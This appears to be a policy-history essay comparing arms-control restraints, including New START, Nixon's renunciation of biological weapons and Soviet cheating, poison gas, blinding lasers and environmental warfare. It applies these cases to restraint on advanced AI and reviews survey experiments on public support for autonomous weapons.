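New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ended without either side withdrawing. The treaty came into force in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023. In 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to respect the numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* urged Washington to accept the offer and also seek some form of verification. President Trump instead called for a new treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since the early 1970s.

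The war in Ukraine is only part of the explanation, because Moscow was still offering to keep New START's limits in the war's fourth year. China's growing arsenal, which the treaty did not cover, gave American officials a separate reason to want more freedom. Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that American officials feel they must be able to deter Russia and China at once, while each of those countries thinks mainly about deterring the United States and its allies. A numerical limit that satisfies all three countries is therefore harder to find than one that satisfied two.

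Domestic politics made a replacement harder still. An administration can let a treaty expire without bargaining with the Senate, but a new treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators. Perkovich notes that administrations usually win support for limits by promising money for weapons that the limits don't cover. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the SALT talks were being used "to sandbag the Congress" into more arms spending.

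### Four ways for a restraint to end

| Route | Case | Warning to other states |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before agreement | Hydrogen bomb | None before the decision |
| Withdrawal by notice | Naval limits | Two years |
| Withdrawal by notice | Mine and cluster munitions bans | Six months |
| Abandonment in war | Submarine rules | None |
| Lapse | New START | Five years from the final extension |

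None of these restraints ended because of undetected cheating. Other countries could count battleships, see that submarines were sinking ships without warning, and read the withdrawal notices. American officials even expected to detect tests that violated the proposed hydrogen bomb pledge. Better verification would have done little to save any of these restraints, except perhaps New START, where the loss of inspections gave opponents of an extension another argument.

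A fifth route is to violate an agreement secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, as it did when it left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although Iran was complying. He suggests that cheating is less risky for governments without opposition parties or a free press, and that many foreign observers think the United States withdraws because it is powerful enough to avoid severe consequences. A government decides whether to withdraw based on what it expects to lose, and a notice period mainly gives its rivals time to prepare.

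## The renunciation of biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, more than two years before the Soviet Union signed a ban on them in 1972. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own program soon after signing, but the United States did not go back to the weapons when it learned of this. The American decision was harder than it looks if the weapons are assumed to have been useless, a common explanation that is only partly true.

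### What the United States gave up

American work on biological weapons began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s, the Army Chemical Corps had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas that produced the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). Two of the agents, the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, were lethal. Three more, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, would make people too ill to fight, and two fungi would destroy wheat and rice. The army had also developed two toxins, poisons that living organisms produce.

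Under US doctrine, the lethal agents were meant to deter a biological attack and, if that failed, to let the president retaliate in kind. The United States also kept the option of using the incapacitating and anticrop agents first.

The US biological weapons program was small. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, reports that the armed forces had eight aircraft spray devices for biological agents and no missiles that could deliver them. The program cost $36.4 million a year, about a fifth as much as the chemical program. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), a guide to the declassified documents, cites a July 1970 inventory that lists 220 pounds of anthrax. The agents decayed, so the army had to keep replacing them, but it stopped in August 1969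 while it waited for a decision.

The production plant mattered more than the stockpile because giving it up ruled out a quick return to biological weapons. A small quantity of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, and the interagency group estimated that without a working plant the country would need two to three years to produce militarily significant amounts.

President Nixon's order of 25 November 1969 limited the US biological program to defensive research and covered incapacitating agents as well as lethal ones. It didn't mention toxins, which are chemicals produced by bacteria. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, by Wampler's account. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the right to develop and stockpile toxins however they were made, and the defense secretary's office favored research into making them synthetically. In February 1970 Nixon renounced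 toxins made by either method. An army major noted in a 1971 thesis that a plant making toxins in quantity would look much like one making germs (Ramsden 1971, in *The Ban on Biological Weapons*). One argument for renouncing toxins was that this resemblance would have made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the United States had kept its word.

### The review of 1969

Public criticism, most of it about chemical agents, set off the review that led to the decision. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway killed thousands of sheep. Thousands of scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson over the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam, and in 1969 a Senate committee voted to remove all $16 million requested for offensive chemical and biological research (Wright, 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). By 19 November Congress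 had passed a law, summarized in the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), restricting the testing, transport and purchase of chemical and biological agents.

Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected the criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May. That summer Laird told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programs, according to records indexed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. As long as officials discussed chemical and biological weapons as one thing, anyone who wanted to keep nerve gas had a reason to defend anthrax too. Britain also separated the two that summer, in a draft treaty that banned only biological weapons.

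Scientists argued for giving up the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent Kissinger, his former colleague, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. A panel of presidential science advisers recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed the recommendation and urged the White House to widely publicize any such decision, because he thought earlier policy had left a great deal of public disbelief.

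That month the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, set out four choices. The United States could keep a full capability, keep only incapacitating agents, do research for both attack and defense, or do research for defense alone. Laird's civilian staff recommended the last option, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. The staff thought the Chiefs might support any of the other three.

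The interagency report contains the best arguments for keeping biological weapons. The weapons might deter an enemy from using its own, and they were an inexpensive hedge against a technical surprise. Incapacitating agents might help prepare an amphibious landing, or let troops take a position with fewer deaths than conventional weapons would cause. These arguments were serious, but they concerned occasional uses, and nobody could identify a war plan that depended on the weapons.

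Officials had more trouble distinguishing offensive from defensive research. On 30 October, according to minutes at the Nixon Library (2019), the council's review group sent the interagency paper back with instructions to clarify the distinction. Officials still conceded in the revised paper that defensive research would require some offensive work. The full council spent most of its 18 November meeting on chemical weapons, which suggests that the biological question was nearly settled. Laird acknowledged afterwards that he had overcome opposition from the military chiefs, but Ramsden found no publicized military opposition after Nixon announced the decision.

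Vietnam probably influenced the decision, though historians disagree about how much. Wright suggests that Nixon compromised with his critics by giving up the weapons of least military value while keeping tear gas and herbicides for the war. Nixon's order did exempt both, so North Vietnam called the announcement a fraud. Nixon also enjoyed the credit, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved as much. But pressure over Vietnam explains the timing better than the choice of weapon. The sheep had died from nerve gas, and the herbicides were chemicals too, yet Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation and gave up the biological one. That difference has to be explained by what the weapons could do.

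### Whether the weapons were useless

The National Security Council staff wrote that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility" and considered them unreliable and hard to control. Nixon told the public much the same, adding that the weapons might cause global epidemics.

The army's own trials had suggested that biological weapons could be effective over large areas. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), Jonathan Tucker reviews Ed Regis's history of the American program and describes Operation Shady Grove, a series of 20 night-time tests in the Pacific in 1964. An attack aircraft sprayed infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys, stationed as far as 100 miles away. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long traveled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If it stayed that long, it crossed about 1,900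 square miles, roughly three times the area of Greater London.

Tucker concludes that the official reasons were "demonstrably false". He argues that the agents behaved fairly predictably in many conditions, and that none of those in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. A footnote to the interagency report's argument about poor control partly supports him. According to the footnote, tests had shown that the agents could be controlled outside a strategic attack, although they needed large safety zones.

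Tucker's verdict is a little too strong. A steady breeze over open water at night is close to ideal for such a weapon, and the interagency group noted considerable uncertainty about how terrain and weather would affect some agents. Still, the trials are good evidence that the weapons could have infected people across an area the size of a large city. The claim that they were "useless" is wrong if it means that they would not have worked.

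Biological weapons can work and still add little to the arsenal of a state that has nuclear weapons. If an enemy sprayed anthrax over an American city, doctors would recognize the attack only when people fell ill, and the government would then have to identify the attacker. If it replied with anthrax, the victims would take days to sicken, and the enemy, having struck first, might already have protected its troops. A nuclear reply would be faster and far more certain. William Safire, then a White House speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

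Ramsden drew a similar conclusion from the public record. He found that the government had come to see biological agents as first-strike weapons, which undercut the old claim that it needed them for deterrence. They might have given the United States an advantage against an unprepared country that couldn't retaliate, but the National Security Council staff thought using them that way would be politically very damaging. They therefore had little military value for the United States in particular, though a country without nuclear weapons could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

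### Keeping mass destruction expensive

That difference gave American officials a reason to want the weapons discredited everywhere. Wright relates that Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, made this argument at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in 1969. The United States had spent enormous sums on nuclear and conventional forces that few countries could match, and that advantage would shrink if dozens of weaker states acquired a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The United States therefore had a strong incentive to discourage them from acquiring biological weapons, which it could hardly do while improving its own.

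The argument depended on the weapons being effective, because there would be no need to discourage rivals from acquiring weapons that didn't work. The interagency group reported that a state with even a limited modern industrial base could acquire at least crude weapons, since much of the technology was public and some drug factories could produce the agents. American cities were also exposed, as the country had no system for detecting a biological attack and no effective protection against a large one.

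Tucker reads Nixon's public statement as sending other governments a misleading message. The United States had shown in secret that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, then announced that they had little military use. It is hard to prove that Nixon intended this. Swyter and others made the argument, but Wright says the precise reasons for the decision remain obscure, and doubts about controlling the weapons were also widespread inside the government.

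It is also uncertain whether the message worked. Tucker thinks many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. That is plausible, but nobody can count the programs that governments decided not to start, and Iraq and South Africa both later started secret ones. The strongest evidence for an effect is diplomatic. By Nixon's own account, only Canada had supported the British draft treaty before his announcement (Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*), and within three years the ban was open for signature.

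### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. In the spring of 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty, and Wright thinks the American renunciation may have helped persuade it. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention that September. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification.

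The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, held a veto. The American interagency group had warned in 1969 that the United States could not detect violations by its own means, and that accepting one treaty it could not verify would make it harder to refuse others.

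They accepted the risk because they had already decided to disarm. The group reasoned that if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, a treaty would make it no less safe and might inhibit other countries. This reasoning is sound, but it compares the treaty only with unilateral disarmament. It does not help in judging whether the other signatories will comply, and the intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was poor. Analysts agreed that the Soviet Union had all the means to build them but knew much less about what it had built.

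### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In the early 1970s its leaders approved a large expansion, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that also made drugs and vaccines. The program, including the military laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax, and tried to engineer strains that would resist treatment.

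In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but it had no right to inspect the site, and experts disagreed about the explanation. Meselson thought for years that the Soviet account was plausible. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

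Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak and that the offensive program had continued after the convention came into force. Defectors had already described the program in detail. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty for 17 years, and other governments had been unable to prove it.

### Why Moscow doubted the American renunciation

When Nixon announced his decision, the Soviet government welcomed it and said he had given in to public pressure at home. Privately, many Soviet officials seem to have thought that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret. They had some grounds for suspicion. The State Department's text of Nixon's order shows that the exception for defensive research also allowed research on offensive uses of germs where defense required it. Wright points out that the legality of an experiment therefore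 depended on its purpose, which an outsider can't observe. Wampler adds that in 1964 J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had led the American program, said that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of toxins and germs, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's orders. Wampler thinks revelations like these probably helped to motivate the Soviet program. The program's expansion was already under way, so they can't have motivated that, but they would have confirmed what its managers believed.

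Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gives the best evidence that the Soviet belief in a hidden American program was sincere. In his memoir *Biohazard*, he recalls expecting to find one when he toured former weapons sites in the United States in December 1991. He found abandoned buildings, and the visit convinced him that the program had ended, after 22 years of public statements had failed to. He is a single witness, however, and he wrote after moving to the United States.

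Suspicion that the Americans were cheating was only one motive for expanding the Soviet program. Soviet biologists had told their leaders that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, and some of them wanted military funding for a science that Stalin had nearly destroyed. A government that believed the Americans were cheating would have expanded its program, but one that believed they had stopped might also have done so to get ahead. The expansion therefore doesn't show which belief mattered more.

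### Why the American program did not return

The United States could have left the convention on three months' notice, but it stayed. Soviet cheating didn't change the American calculation very much. Nixon's advisers had assumed from the start that the Soviet Union could build biological weapons, and had concluded that American biological weapons would be a poor response. A larger Soviet arsenal was a good reason to improve vaccines, detectors and intelligence, but it did little to strengthen the case for retaliating with anthrax when the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads. In Jervis's terms, the United States could be cheated without suffering much additional harm.

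Other circumstances helped. The evidence arrived slowly and became indisputable only after the Cold War had ended. Rebuilding the factories would have taken years and required an open fight in Congress. Few people in the armed forces still had careers that depended on the weapons, because the Defense Department had given up Pine Bluff's production plant and limited biological research to defense. None of these would necessarily have stopped a president who thought the weapons essential, so the arsenal's low military value still looks like the main reason.

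Regis called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others kept their programs. Tucker considers this too harsh in his Issues in Science and Technology review. Regis would be right if the decision had been meant mainly to disarm the Soviet Union, but it has held up much better as a decision about what the United States needed.

### Attempts to add verification

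In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open biological sites to one another. Visits to civilian sites went ahead, but the arrangement broke down over access to military laboratories, and Russia's main military biological sites stayed closed to the other two.

Members of the convention meanwhile spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections. The administration of George W. Bush rejected it in July 2001, doubting that it could verify compliance and fearing that inspectors would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. This fear is a clear example of the monitoring trade-off. The United States did have sensitive work to protect. That September three New York Times journalists reported on secret American projects, including a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier form of anthrax, and wrote that some officials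 feared the work might violate the convention. The administration called it defensive. Soviet officials had worried about this kind of ambiguity between defensive research and prohibited work.

In compliance reports since 2021, including that of April 2025, the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological programs. Russia denies this and has accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. In November 2022, Russia used the complaint procedure to ask the Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favor, and the request failed. The procedure has never produced an accepted finding about any country.

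Since 2023, a working group in Geneva has been discussing ways to strengthen the convention, including new bodies to examine compliance and follow advances in biology. Governments failed to agree on a package in December 2024, and the talks continued in 2025. That September, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Establishing the purpose of a laboratory's research has been the central difficulty since 1969, and he did not explain how software would do it.

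The United States kept to Nixon's renunciation, apart from the CIA's hidden stock and continuing disputes over what counts as defensive work. The Soviet Union broke its own promise on a vast scale, and if the American findings are correct, Russia is still breaking it. In other countries, the convention has at least led governments to deny having biological weapons. That result was tolerable for a country with nuclear weapons, but much less reassuring for one that had no other way to deter a biological attack.

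## A comparison of restraints that held and restraints that broke

The United States kept its renunciation of biological weapons while the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale, but the 1958 nuclear test moratorium collapsed without any proven cheating. An explanation that fits one case may fail on the other. Structured comparison, which means asking the same questions about every case, makes such failures easier to see. Poison gas, blinding lasers and environmental warfare are useful additional cases because states could have used these weapons and mostly didn't.

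### Poison gas

An international declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain and France soon began using gas too. CNAS estimates that gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1 percent of the dead. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas but not its possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate.

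In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Japan used poison gas in China, and Germany murdered people with poison gas in the Holocaust, but the main armies in Europe didn't use gas against one another except in a few incidents.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned making or owning the weapons. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies the accusation. International inspectors later found tear gas, which the convention also bans in war, in samples from the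 Ukrainian front, but did not say who had used it.

### Military culture

Between the wars, governments condemned gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War wanting to avoid all three, but only the restraint on gas survived. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) attributes the difference to each armed service's beliefs about how to win wars. A service tends to push for escalation when the forbidden method suits its usual way of fighting, and to resist it otherwise.

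Legro concentrates on accidents, which give a military service a pretext to escalate if it wants one. After German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. The Royal Air Force had believed for two decades that bombing could break an enemy's morale. Accidents involving gas did not lead to retaliation. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 a German raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Gas spread through the harbor and town, and the Allies tried to keep it secret. Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers had resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and German officers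 thought it would slow their armored advances.

An explanation based on military culture fits all seven episodes that Legro scores. The view that armed services always favor escalation fits three, and theories based on the confusion of battle and on fear of a surprise attack fit two each. But Legro selected the episodes and judged the predictions himself. He also left out the most obvious rival explanation, that each side calculated it would lose from a gas war, because he was studying escalation that states did not intend.

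His own evidence also suggests that culture may only delay escalation. The German army was skeptical of gas in the First World War but used it to try to break the stalemate. The Royal Navy had a low opinion of submarine attacks on trade, yet Britain was making unrestricted attacks on German shipping by spring 1940.

### The taboo on gas

*Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, argues that the taboo on gas weapons arose partly by chance. Delegates accepted the 1899 ban because they thought it hardly mattered. After the First World War, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of future attacks to win tariffs and funding, which helped create demand for a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a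 complete ban instead, and delegates accepted it as a restatement of existing law. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

The taboo, on this account, kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon that officers could use without a political decision. It also changed what governments were willing to say. Germany openly defended gas in 1915 as no crueler than artillery. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, didn't admit it until the last year of the war, and still endorsed the general ban. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, thinks the Syrian attack reinforced the norm, since both sides denied responsibility. The denials are good evidence that governments expected condemnation, but weak evidence that the taboo restrained them. It is hard to imagine any evidence against the taboo's strength if both obeying it and breaking it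 count in its favor.

Mutual deterrence is a simpler explanation for Europe, where each side could have answered gas with gas. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies also refrained when the enemy couldn't retaliate, as in Korea and in the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. They add that American forces could have used gas very effectively against Japanese troops in caves. The Pacific example is less clear than they suggest, because the British army feared in 1942 that Japan would retaliate with gas in India. Their better argument is that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from burning cities. Deterrence alone therefore doesn't explain why using gas seemed a more serious step.

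Other writers think gas wasn't useful enough. Legro (2000) reports in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that Germany had many of its newest agents only in forms it could not deliver, was short of raw materials, and had won its early victories without gas. He adds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces. The German case therefore supports several explanations.

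### Blinding lasers and environmental warfare

On 31 August 1995 the US Army ordered fifty rifle-mounted lasers that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) explains that both decisions could stand because the army classed the weapon as a device against optical equipment, although a soldier's binoculars would focus the beam on his eye. American military lawyers had previously considered deliberate blinding legal.

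An international protocol adopted that October used much the same definition as Perry's. According to the ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, many officials had resisted the idea of limiting harm to soldiers during combat. The ICRC, which campaigned for the ban, expected the lasers to spread widely because they were small arms. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) found that the Pentagon had cancelled several programs but seemed to be turning others into dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily.

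The United States had already tried environmental warfare when it renounced it in 1972. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to muddy North Vietnamese supply routes, though officials told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that they couldn't verify how much rain this had added. A 1977 convention banned techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". A few days of extra rain over one road might not qualify, so the convention may permit much of what the United States had done.

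### Eleven restraints compared

The table rates each restraint from the viewpoint of the governments that had to decide whether to keep it. The first five rows list restraints that held.

| Restraint | Military value as judged at the time | Alternatives | Ease of detection | Rival's conduct | Outcome | Source for value, and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas between Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Considerable | Explosives, firebombs | Easy once used | Held back, with stocks ready | Held | British military papers in Legro; good for Britain, weaker for Germany |
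| US biological weapons, from 1969 | Low | Nuclear weapons | Hard | Soviet Union cheated | Held | Interagency review of 1969; good |
| Environmental warfare, from 1977 | Low or unknown | Ordinary bombing | Hard for small effects | No proven breach | Held | Senate testimony of 1974; weak |
| Blinding lasers, from 1995 | Disputed | Guns, dazzlers | Hard before use | China had marketed one | Mostly held | Human Rights Watch; weak, since it sought a ban |
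| Nuclear tests, from 1992 | Disputed | Past test data, later simulation | Easy except for very small tests | Moscow had already stopped | Held | American debate of 1992; fair |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High for the Joint Chiefs, disputed by scientists | Atomic bombs | Fairly easy once tested | Unknown, but officials expected a program | Never adopted | Papers written before the decision; good |
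| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High for the Soviet military, disputed in Washington | Existing warheads | Hard underground | United States paused but prepared to test | Broke | American intelligence on Soviet motives; weak |
| Naval limits, 1922–36 | High | Cruisers, until 1930 | Easy | Britain and the United States largely complied | Japan left | Japanese naval planning; good |
| Submarine rules, 1936–41 | High for the German navy, low for the British | Few for Germany | Easy | Britain armed merchant ships | Broke in war | Legro; good |
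| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | Apparently high | Nuclear weapons | Hard | United States stopped, but Moscow doubted it | Broke secretly | Later accounts by insiders; weak |
| Mine ban in five states near Russia | Higher after 2022 | Artillery, drones | Easier for use than for stocks | Russia never joined | All five left | Ministers' statements of 2025; fair, since they were defending a decision |

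The other columns are also uncertain in places. The outcomes are fairly certain, except that small breaches of the rules on lasers and environmental warfare could go unnoticed. The detection ratings are approximate because they are based on inspection disputes, intelligence assessments and the nature of the weapons. The entries on alternatives are the most open to dispute, because anyone who wants a weapon can say that the substitutes are inadequate. The rivals' conduct is well documented in most rows, but there is much less evidence of what governments believed about it, especially in Moscow.

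### Usefulness without hindsight

If historians call a weapon useless because states gave it up, they cannot then cite its low military value to explain why states gave it up. Price and Tannenwald object to the dictum that states ban only useless weapons, and point out that armed forces often rated gas highly. A fair test of whether military value explains restraint can use only judgments that officials recorded before they decided, or at least before anyone knew the outcome.

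Judged this way, the simplest version fails for gas. Legro cites a 1939 British review that predicted more use of chemical troops in a future war than in the last one. After trials that December, British officers wrote that "we have at our disposal a potential weapon of great value". Lasers are also a doubtful case. Drollette (2014) quotes the analyst William Arkin, who called their military benefit "minor—and redundant", but Arkin was applauding the ban. The Pentagon had by some estimates spent more than $400 million on such weapons, which suggests that some people there saw more value in them. But it had not fully fielded any of them, so the spending doesn't prove that they worked well.

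The explanation is stronger when it compares gas with the alternatives. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff didn't want gas to displace explosive and incendiary bombs, which they considered well tried. Legro replies that the bombing campaign wasn't working as intended and that air force culture kept the chiefs from seeing this. He may be right, but then the two explanations overlap, because culture influenced which weapon the chiefs thought useful, and that judgment influenced the decision.

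In all five restraints that held, governments had another way to fight or deter. But the United States already had atomic bombs in 1949 and still went on to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in 1972 and still pursued biological weapons. A good alternative therefore seems to help restraint last but doesn't guarantee it. This explanation fits the biological cases especially poorly, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons but made opposite choices about biological ones. The Soviet Union doubted that the United States had stopped, and it expected more from genetic engineering than the United States did.

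### What the other explanations miss

Ease of detection does not distinguish the restraints that held from those that broke. Restraints held on American biological weapons, environmental warfare and blinding lasers, which were all hard to monitor, but broke on warships and sinkings, which other governments could easily see. This may be partly because states accept poor monitoring only for weapons they can do without. Detection still mattered for the Soviet biological program, which could hardly have lasted so long in the open.

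Reciprocity explains the gas and submarine cases well. It does not explain why the United States upheld its renunciation of biological weapons despite Soviet cheating, or why Norway kept the mine ban although Russia had never joined. Nor does it explain why Japan left the naval limits while its main rivals were largely complying. Officials' beliefs about a rival sometimes mattered more than the rival's actions. In the hydrogen bomb debate, officials were responding to what they expected the Soviet Union to do, because it had not yet acted.

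Military culture explains some choices made during war but few made in peacetime. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep more biological weapons options, but Nixon overruled them. Culture also does not easily explain the American order for unrestricted submarine warfare, because the crews had trained mainly to attack warships.

Stigma helps explain why armies treated gas differently from fire, and why they did not use gas in some wars against weaker opponents. But governments had also condemned bombing civilians and sinking merchant ships without warning, and those restraints collapsed. Truman's scientific advisers raised moral objections to the hydrogen bomb, but the United States still built it. Stigma seems to have worked best when armed forces already preferred other weapons.

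Jervis's older point about vulnerability fits these cases better than any single column does. Restraint tends to last when officials think they could tolerate a rival having the weapon, and alternatives make that easier to believe. The evidence is limited, because the eleven cases were not chosen at random and several involve the same governments.

### Where AI fits

| Column | Entry for advanced AI | Disputed? |
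|---|---|---|
| Military value | Possibly very high, but uncertain | Yes |
| Alternatives | Existing AI systems and conventional forces | Yes |
| Ease of detection | Hard for software, perhaps easier for large computing sites | Yes |
| Conduct of the rival | Competing, with an uncertain response to an offer of restraint | Only the likely response |
| Outcome | Open | No |

Uncertainty about a weapon's military value could weaken restraint. CNAS argues that states are reluctant to give up a capability before they know what it is worth. Gas in 1914–15 is an example. Germany was looking for a way out of the stalemate, didn't know how little gas would achieve, and feared that France would use it first. False American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear.

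The entry on alternatives depends on what a slowdown would stop. A slowdown that let governments keep their existing models would resemble the pause in nuclear testing since 1992, in which states kept their tested warheads. But an official who thinks the next generation of AI will be decisive would see existing models as a poor substitute, much as the Joint Chiefs in 1949 saw atomic bombs as a poor substitute for the hydrogen bomb.

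Detection is disputed for practical reasons. Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, rules about features that outsiders can observe, or restrictions on computing hardware. Hardware restrictions would probably suit a general slowdown best, because they don't depend on what a program is for.

A rule about AI would also be harder to define than the ban on gas. CNAS compares "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". The laser protocol avoided a similar difficulty by banning only weapons designed to blind, though it left room for lasers that could blind people while officially serving another purpose. Lamberth and Scharre write that states may find it easier to ban weapons their forces don't yet rely on. Banning AI weapons will therefore get harder as armed forces build AI into their operations.

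## Experiments and simulation games on support for restraint

Archives can show that officials cited a rival when they gave up a restraint, but not whether they would have kept it if nobody had mentioned the rival. Survey experiments get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the wording. Most of these experiments are about weapons, and very few are about limits on AI.

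### Autonomous weapons

In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published experiments on American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Some respondents were given no context, while others read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz 2016) reports that support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a talk that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already building the weapons.

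Opposition to the weapons probably did not go away entirely. With no context, 48 percent of Horowitz's respondents opposed them, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, points out that 50 percent were still strongly opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. The framing may therefore have won over the undecided more than the opponents, though the two questions may not be directly comparable. Horowitz also used a convenience sample rather than a representative one, although its baseline results resembled those of Carpenter's earlier survey.

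Carpenter mainly objects that Horowitz tested only arguments for the weapons and never told respondents that they might malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz replied that Carpenter's survey had already established public opposition, and that he wanted to know whether it would persist after people heard a good argument for the weapons. Carpenter's case is stronger if the aim is to learn what people believe. Horowitz's design is closer to what happens when a government announces that security requires a weapon, although in a real debate opponents would respond.

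A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, measured how readily opposition to autonomous drones can give way. In June 2022, 999 American adults read about a United Nations mission against insurgents in Nigeria and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. With no information about the risk to civilians, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were about twice as high among respondents who read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents (p = 0.034). They were about ten times higher again when the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make that mistake (p < 0.001). Applied to the 7 percent baseline, those ratios imply support of roughly 13 percent and then 60 percent. A larger safety advantage added no significant further support, and neither did a promise to hold officers accountable for unlawful deaths.

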